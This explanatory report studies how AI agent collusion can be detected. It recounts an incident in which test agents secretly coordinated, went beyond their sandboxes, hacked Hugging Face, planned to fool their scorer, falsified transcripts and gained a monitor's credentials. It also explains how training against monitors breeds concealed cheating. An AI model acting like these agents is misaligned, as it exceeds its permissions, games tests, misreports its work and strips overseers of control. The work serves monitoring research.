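The researchers collected 2,082 runs using five models and two sets of tools, and the attack succeeded in 428 of those runs. They trained a classifier on statistics about the text seen so far, such as its length and how random its characters look. The classifier flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually with about 12 steps left in the run, so an operator could have stopped the agents before the attacker's program collected the fragments.

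The classifier's false-positive rate was about 1% in runs without fragments, but 27.6% across all runs labelled safe. The safe runs included 553 in which the tools had planted fragments but the attack had failed, and the published rates imply that the classifier flagged roughly 80% of these. An operator would probably want those alarms, because someone had tampered with the tools. The 1% rate is therefore a better guide to how often the classifier would interrupt legitimate work.

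But we can learn little from this success about combining evidence. The researchers also trained a detector that used only the current step. The table compares the two detectors at a false-positive rate of about 1% in runs without fragments. For the last two rows, the researchers rewrote the encrypted fragments as ordinary English words.

| Fragments | Length of the text available | Run so far | Current step only |
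|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Rewritten as words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Rewritten as words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

The current step was enough to detect the attack because a block of random-looking characters stands out in a table of salaries or a weather report. A detector can flag such a fragment even though no single fragment reveals what the program does. To show that a monitor can combine evidence across steps, researchers would need an attack in which each step looks normal by itself.

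The last row comes closer to such a test. With the most obvious clues gone, remembering earlier steps raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points, although both detectors missed more than half of the attacks. The detector with a memory did better on all five models when the tools searched a database, but worse on four of the five when the tools fetched weather, news and geographic data.

The classifier also depended on the tools it was trained on. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a version without length information on the weather, news and geographic tools, its F1 score on the database tools was zero. It still ranked attacks above safe runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its threshold was wrong for text that looked so different. An operator would have to set a new threshold for each new group of tools.

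### Finding collusion nobody planted

Researchers planted nearly all the misconduct in these experiments, except among the agents that approved each other's work. They therefore knew which runs to label collusive, and could rerun them with the code removed or the message blocked. This is a sensible way to check whether a detector can work at all, but it doesn't show how often the detector would catch agents that devised their own method, or how often it would mistake ordinary cooperation for collusion.

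The experiments also largely fixed in advance who might be colluding. Denamganaï's test started with a known speaker and partner, Kaur's monitor looked at scheduled messages between cartel members, and Deception Split assumed two colluders among four agents. Four agents can form only 11 groups of two or more, but 20 agents can form 1,048,555 (2ⁿ − n − 1 for n agents), and each group tested adds another chance of a false alarm.

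Colluders may not know each other in advance. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some models can identify willing partners through public messages that monitors often fail to flag.

Agents that expect a test may also behave differently. None of the tests described here has faced attacks comparable to the two months of attacks on the monitor that groups requests across accounts. Denamganaï assumes that the colluders neither know about the test nor adapt to it. Das and colleagues later told colluding agents that they were being monitored. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, the probes still ranked most cases correctly, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

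The number of replies needed to replay messages also matters when nobody knows whom to suspect. If 100 agents all read each other's messages, testing each sender with each recipient once, at 46 replies per test, would take about 455,000 replies. Like the competition authorities, a developer could instead use outcome screens, which take little compute, to choose a few pairs and then replay only their messages. But agents that kept their prices or results within the normal range would pass the screen, so the developer would never apply the more sensitive test to them.

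Replaying a message also requires a record of it, so replay would not work on a private channel that nobody logs. An outcome screen could still detect the channel's effects.

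## The OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing created an unauthorised message board, used it to organise themselves and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No researcher had told them to work together, so their case is useful for checking detection methods that researchers have mostly tried on collusion they set up themselves.

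Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI wrote a technical account of the incident and how it responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

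### Notes in a package store

The agents worked in sandboxes, most of which had no direct internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them read and write files in the store.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, partly by using information from the notes. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI does not report any action that followed.

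In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check for open connections on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

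The agents' heavy traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July, without the old messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The responders had found the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered.

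By 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as folder names. During the weeks the earlier board existed, OpenAI had trained the main model involved, and erasing the old messages could not undo that training.

### The breach and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential data, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on it. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

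Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity involving the package store, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion and had found the same outside account in its own investigation, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

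OpenAI said in its first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which fairly describes the alert on 19 July. But OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only by comparing evidence with the victim, about a week after the breach had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

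### How the agents organised themselves

OpenAI began launching agents on ExploitGym on 7 July, eventually running tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, but these ran with reduced safeguards.

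Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it detailed notes. The newcomer became the most important early coordinator. While it was active, it sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

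But it did not control the whole group. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators took over for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also developed rules for sharing resources, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked badly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead. After another agent accidentally impersonated a peer, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

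Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might end their runs. Several volunteers did crash or end their runs. This qualifies the earlier description of the incident as one in which no agent ended up worse off. A detector that looks for agents that benefit from cooperating could have missed these volunteers.

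### Why they worked together

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, because the benchmark mistakenly specified a vulnerability that did not allow a break-in. The agents kept trying, and OpenAI found that the longer they could reason, the more likely they were to end up on the board. There, agents with different tasks shared an interest in finding a way to get a passing score without solving their tasks.

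The two reports differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding solutions. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a similar explanation but refers to a single agent. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' chains of thought, concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

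Wijk's team had AI agents classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By this classification, which allowed several motives per agent, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping peers. The team did not check these labels carefully, and the first two motives overlap, since another agent's records might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. Still, an investigator watching only for stolen answers might have overlooked two days of preparation for deceiving the scorer.

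### The missed signals

The evidence available to OpenAI grew stronger over two months, but different people saw different parts of it.

| Date | Available signal | Who noticed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Notes in shared storage, unauthorised internet access | An internal team | None reported |
| 27 June | Port sweep, use of the store as a message board | On-call responders | Let the run continue |
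| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic and an outage, unauthorised administrator account | Incident responders | Rebuild the store, then resume tests |
| 8–13 July | New message board, common targets, explicit chains of thought | Nobody at OpenAI until later | None |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Security staff | Stop the tests and investigate |

A chain of thought that mentioned the board was also available in May and June, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on agents its staff used for programming and paid less attention to research runs like these.

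The responders on 27 June had the best chance to intervene, because they had connected suspicious network activity to a particular test and found that its agents were communicating. A cybersecurity test is supposed to produce odd network activity, which may explain why they let it continue, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. In early July, responders treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. They blocked the route agents had used to become administrators but did not investigate why agents in separate runs had been cooperating.

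Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the May and June episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". The table does make events look clearer than they were at the time, because it leaves out all the alerts that led nowhere. But the staff already knew by 27 June that the agents had a message board.

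### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two days of its start. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helps the company separate real threats from everyday noise in its security records. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several signals, and no single alert revealed it.

Investigators then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This let them reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the stolen credentials within hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So the investigators ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers.

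The comparison with OpenAI makes Hugging Face look slightly better than it should, because Hugging Face had an easier task. An outsider running commands on a company's production servers is a clear violation, whatever the purpose. OpenAI had to recognise misconduct among agents that it had started and told to break into software. Hugging Face also did not need to find out whether the attackers were colluding. On 16 July it could describe a swarm of automated sandboxes, but it did not know which model was behind them or that hundreds of separate runs had joined together.

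Even so, its method resembles how a platform combines weak traces from many accounts. OpenAI had similar material by early July. It knew about the port sweep, the message board, the traffic and the administrator account. These facts pointed to a group of agents acting together, but OpenAI handled them as separate problems.

### Which platform methods would have applied

Platforms usually have to infer that accounts are in contact. These agents addressed one another by name in nearly 25,000 messages on the main board, so a developer could have drawn a network of senders and recipients from the messages, without estimating how similar the agents were.

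The chance baseline was also unusually simple. OpenAI explains that it keeps agents isolated from each other in most training and testing, but lets them delegate work to other agents in some runs. The ExploitGym runs were among the isolated ones, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. The agents exchanged 1,188 messages, which can't be a coincidence in the way that similar solutions from copies of one model can. A monitor would only have needed a list of the runs that were allowed to communicate.

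Other methods from platforms would have helped in different ways:

- **Shared resources.** Thousands of agents legitimately installed packages from the same store, so using it was no sign of collusion. Writing notes to it was. A rule that flagged any agent for creating unexpected files or folders would have needed no statistics.
- **Jumps in volume.** Facebook's staff looked for these in 2017, and the traffic that brought down the store was an extreme case. By then, though, agents had been exchanging notes for more than seven weeks.
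- **Common targets.** The agents used the same stolen credentials and attacked the same company, although their assigned tasks concerned many different programs. Linking runs by such rare traces would probably have exposed the group.
- **Synchronised changes.** On 11 July the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. A shared scheduler would not explain why they all turned to Hugging Face days after they started.

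Weighting by rarity would have been most useful early on, when few agents had visited the message board. Suppose 20,000 agents use the store. If 50 of them have visited the board, the weighting described earlier gives a shared visit a score of ln(20,000 / 50), or about 6.0. Once 1,200 have visited, the score falls to ln(20,000 / 1,200), or about 2.8. A shared visit becomes less distinctive as more agents use the board, but particular credentials and mailboxes remain rare.

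A baseline taken from the store's own traffic could also have been misleading. Wijk's team obtained a copy of the part of the store that the agents had used as their main board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Judging from a sample of the remainder, the team believes that more than 90% related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. An analyst who shuffled this data to estimate normal behavior would have counted the cheating as normal. The developer would have needed a baseline from a period or a group of runs that it knew to be clean.

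The events also support the warning that copies of a model can behave alike without contact. On 8 July agents set up two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Later, two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. An investigator who saw only the matching inventions could not have told whether one agent had copied the other. Wijk's team often could, because it had records of what each agent had read.

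Removing the most central account, a common response to a coordinated network, would probably have achieved little, because the board's founder had handed its work to another instance and new coordinators appeared when the attack began. More than 50 agents had joined within hours, so a developer would have had to close the channel and stop the runs.

Platforms also receive reports from ordinary users, but OpenAI got none from its agents. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some recognised that the attack was wrong, and one refused to take part after identifying it as malicious, but a developer that relied on honest copies to report the others would not have learned of the attack this way.

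All this coordination was open. The messages used abbreviations and were often hard for people to follow without context, but they were in a store that OpenAI controlled, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Detecting the coordination required someone to read the messages and recognise what they implied, but it did not require testing them for hidden meanings, as researchers have done in simulated markets. The incident therefore provides little evidence of whether a developer could detect agents that hide a code in innocent-looking messages.

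### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught it?

Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring to cover training and testing of its most advanced models. OpenAI claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The timing is plausible. The main board opened at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 on 11 July. To meet the claim, the system had to page someone by 04:38 on 10 July, almost 30 hours after the board opened. By then the agents had sent thousands of messages, and many had described the situation frankly. A capable monitor should have little trouble flagging reasoning like that of one agent, which later justified the attack in its chain of thought with the words "external infrastructure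 exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

OpenAI has tested another safeguard, its "auto-review" system, on records of the incident. The system uses a second model to check actions that require special permissions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. This evidence is more specific than the claim about paging, for which OpenAI gives no experiment or figures.

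That claim calls for caution. METR did not verify it, because its investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and their inquiry did not cover safeguards. OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied in detail. If it adjusted its monitor after reading these transcripts, the monitor's success on them is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, since a detector that does well on familiar attacks may miss new ones.

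OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system produces, either. If it monitored a million harmless runs a week and paged someone about 0.1% of them, staff would receive 1,000 false pages a week, or about six an hour. Cheating is common in training, according to OpenAI's review, so many other pages might concern real but minor misconduct. Staff would have had to pick out a page about a message board from among all of these.

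The larger uncertainty is how staff would have responded to an earlier page. When an alert reached them on 27 June, they found the message board but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff had followed such a rule, an earlier page would probably have prevented the breach. Their response in June suggests that the page alone might not have been enough.

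The monitor also depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. These agents did so even while planning to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning, but suggest that they may have written so openly because of OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on their chains of thought. A model trained differently might reveal less of its plans in its reasoning.

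### Altered transcripts

The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, so the records themselves may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. All of these falsifications were small tests that were easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one known case and more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. They found no case in which an agent had succeeded in editing earlier parts of its transcript.

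OpenAI reports that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of their actions "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the 96 altered transcripts came from OpenAI.

Both statements could still be true. OpenAI may keep another record for its graders and monitors, separate from the transcripts it gave to METR, or it may not have counted small tests as attempts to manipulate the logs. Neither report settles this, but OpenAI could by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors receive and publishing the result.

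Until then, it is safest to treat the transcripts as reliable evidence of what the group did overall, but not of every individual action. The board's messages and Hugging Face's own records independently confirm the main events. Wijk's team also saw no interest among the agents in altering their chains of thought, and the transcript still showed the agents' steps to prepare a false entry. A monitor that read the reasoning along with the actions would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the preparations, even if it then saw a false result.

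People who run fake accounts can delete posts or rent new network addresses, but they can't normally reach the platform's internal logs. OpenAI's agents, however, were working inside the company's own systems. By 19 July, they had obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that was monitoring them. OpenAI does not report that they used the credentials to interfere with the tool, which raised the alert that day. But a developer can't assume that its records are out of its agents' reach, so it needs at least one copy that the agents can't change.

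## From alert to investigation and response

After a detector flags a suspicious group, people have to check whether the suspicion is right, stop any harm and work out what happened. Their response also gives the group information. When Meta removes a network of accounts, for example, the operators learn that something gave them away.

### How Meta removes a network

An investigation can start with a tip. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network in Ghana that Meta found after OpenAI shared information about a small part of it. Meta's investigators found fake accounts that managed a Page and commented on their own content, probably to make an invented youth movement look popular. The investigators also linked the network to a marketing firm with an office in Ghana. Meta removed 42 Facebook accounts, 33 Instagram accounts and one Page before the country's election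 in December 2024.

Meta warns that someone who shares a campaign's links or engages with its posts doesn't necessarily belong to it. The person may simply have believed what the campaign posted, so investigators need corroborating evidence.

After Meta removes a network, it uses automated and manual detection to look for connected accounts. It also publishes the case, along with web domains and other indicators that outsiders can search for. Anthropic responds similarly when people misuse Claude. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it disrupts the operation, uses what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

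Meta published its threat reports quarterly until May 2025 and now publishes two a year. It announced a new format in August 2025, and according to its own list, the next report did not appear until December. The first report of 2026 came out on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the second in August. Outside researchers may therefore wait months for the details of a case.

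### A network that kept coming back

Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, shows that a removal may not end a campaign. When Meta first reported on it in 2022, its operators ran websites that imitated real news outlets and used social media to send people there. Meta kept blocking the web domains, and by late 2024 the operators had stopped posting links on its apps. Instead, they ran ads that had a few words over an image and no link, which Meta thinks was meant to avoid software that looks for links and keywords. By February 2025, Meta had published ten updates on the campaign and more than 6,000 indicators.

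In late January 2026 Doppelganger's activity on Meta's apps suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same tactics but a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. In late May it returned to France and Germany. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it had started several smaller campaigns with different methods, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

Investigators could still connect some of these campaigns to Doppelganger, because an operator can replace its accounts in a day but needs longer to change its habits and suppliers. One campaign used 10 Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts to promote invented news brands. Its advertisements sent readers through a complicated series of redirects, as Doppelganger's had in 2023 and 2024. Another network had outsourced work to a contractor that Doppelganger also used.

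Meta concedes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." But disruption made Doppelganger less useful to its clients, since an advertisement without a link can't bring anyone to a fake news site. Meta also says that its systems usually block the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. That claim is harder to assess, because Meta can't count the ones it misses. The campaign appears to run at higher volume on other platforms.

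### What enforcement teaches an operator

Real users in Benin ran a network of Pages that claimed to be French. After Meta removed the Pages, the operators switched to fake and hijacked accounts, routed their connections through other countries to appear to be in France, and disguised their text to confuse automated detection. They didn't need to know how Meta had found them, because they could change everything that might have given them away.

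A more careful operator could learn which clue exposed its accounts. Suppose it runs five groups of accounts, each with a different tactic, and two groups disappear on the same day. The operator can compare them with the three that survived and move its remaining accounts to the safer tactics. A platform reveals less if it waits until it has identified all five groups and removes them together, but the network can do more harm in the meantime. Publishing indicators involves a similar trade-off, because operators can read them too.

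AI agents can also adapt to a detector they have only read about. The agents in the July incident mistakenly believed, from reading the paper describing ExploitGym, that the scorer would check their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer in a way the scorer might reject, and that they sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

### Training against a monitor

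Unlike a platform, a developer can change the model itself. It could lower the model's reward in training whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour. The risk is that the model learns to evade the monitor instead of learning not to misbehave.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a task and loses 2 points if a monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor catches a share p of the cheating, cheating earns an average of

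1 − 2p.

If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, open cheating earns −0.8 points and concealed cheating earns 0.8. On a task the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0. Training would discourage open cheating but favour concealed cheating over honesty. The monitor would have to catch more than half of the concealed cheating for honesty to score higher.

OpenAI researchers reported experiments in 2025 that produced this effect. When they penalised a model for planning to cheat in its chain of thought, some of the cheating stopped, but the model also learned to cheat without writing down its intention. The developer then has fewer alerts and a less informative chain of thought, and may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

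Evidence from 2026 shows the related danger of rewarding behaviour that graders fail to notice. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review also found that agents' unauthorised communication stayed about as common throughout one training run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

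OpenAI says it keeps chains of thought away from the automated graders that determine rewards. A monitor can read the reasoning and alert staff, but the model earns no reward for making its reasoning look innocent. Some indirect pressure remains. If staff abandon training runs that trigger alerts and continue the others, they may still select models that the monitor can't read. OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that identify and discourage misaligned behaviour during training. Even if these score only a model's actions, the model may learn to misbehave in ways they don't detect.

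As a precaution, a developer could keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never influence training or the choice of model. If the usual monitor's alerts fell while the separate monitor's did not, the developer would have reason to suspect concealment. Platforms have no equivalent, because their opponents see the results of every removal.

### OpenAI's new alert rules

OpenAI wants its expanded chain-of-thought monitoring to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that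 would stop a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

The pause rule puts the burden of proof on staff who want to let a run continue, as the responders did on 27 June.

The events of 19 July suggest that speed matters too. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took control of one of the machines hosting the package store. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented both, but staff would not have known what to pause because they did not connect the alert to ExploitGym until later. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can stop all runs of one type at once.

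Thirty minutes can also be too long. If notification and the decision each took the full half hour, the agents would have an hour before a pause. On 11 July, they posted Hugging Face's credentials on their board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its server. But they did not run their own commands on the server for another 11 hours, so a pause after an hour would still have prevented most of the damage.

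### What false alarms cost

At the earlier hypothetical rate of 1,000 false pages a week, spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or the full working week of 12 or 13 people. That assumes only one person handles each page, whereas OpenAI's rule involves several teams. Overworked staff may start to dismiss familiar alerts without much investigation, or ask for a higher threshold.

Pausing also delays research. A pause is worthwhile on average if

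probability that the alert is real × harm prevented > cost of the pause.

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm when an alert is correct, staff should pause whenever the probability that it is correct exceeds 0.5%. They could be wrong 199 times out of 200 and still break even. If pausing a large training run costs $1 million, the probability has to exceed 10%.

By comparison, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake. That figure covers individual posts, not networks, but a platform could hardly accept 199 wrongful removals for every correct one, because each would silence someone. A mistaken pause mostly wastes the developer's time and computing power, so the developer can act on much weaker evidence.

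### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Once staff have stopped the agents, they still need to find out what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the METR and Redwood investigators, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read each one and nearly 100 years of full-time work to read them all.

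The investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the reading, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters because they interfered with the analysis.

The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. They explained each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and summarised what they found. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check.

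The team also tested whether it had the right transcripts. On the second visit, it took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that the roughly 285 transcripts it had contained only a minority of the attack's activity, and OpenAI later put the share at about 30%. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. When the team repeated the test with 100 messages, the team's own agents found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

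The extra data changed the findings. The team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would not have mentioned the falsification.

### An investigator from the same family

Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect that other errors remain.

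Bias may be a bigger problem. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was investigating. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. This fits the earlier finding that models rate similar models more highly.

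The team also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose. The team noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would sabotage this inquiry, but he expects that future investigators probably won't be able to say the same.

A future team could give a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and compare the results. Models from different companies share some mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence, but people could start by reading the passages where the models disagree. The developer would have to either send confidential transcripts outside the company or run the other company's model on its own servers.

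### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics argued that OpenAI had too much control for the inquiry to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could redact any non-public information from the report. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July was also out of scope. METR depends on companies for access to future incidents, so it has a reason not to offend them.

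Wijk and colleagues partly accept this last point. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the API credits, and the team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. They add that OpenAI let them question its researchers and invited them back twice to work with more data.

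The published report includes findings that are awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts, so the right to redact did not produce a whitewash. The restricted scope is a more serious limitation. The inquiry covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but readers have to rely on OpenAI to explain why its training produced such agents.

### METR's proposals

METR had described a more thorough inquiry in late July, before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

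Under these proposals, investigators would find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

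Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data and run the models themselves. They might also use ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could show, for example, whether agents would still set up message boards if their training had never rewarded them for working together.

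Wijk's team had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the team from testing how the model would behave in other situations. OpenAI has kept copies in restricted storage, so it could still let investigators run the model in a secure environment.
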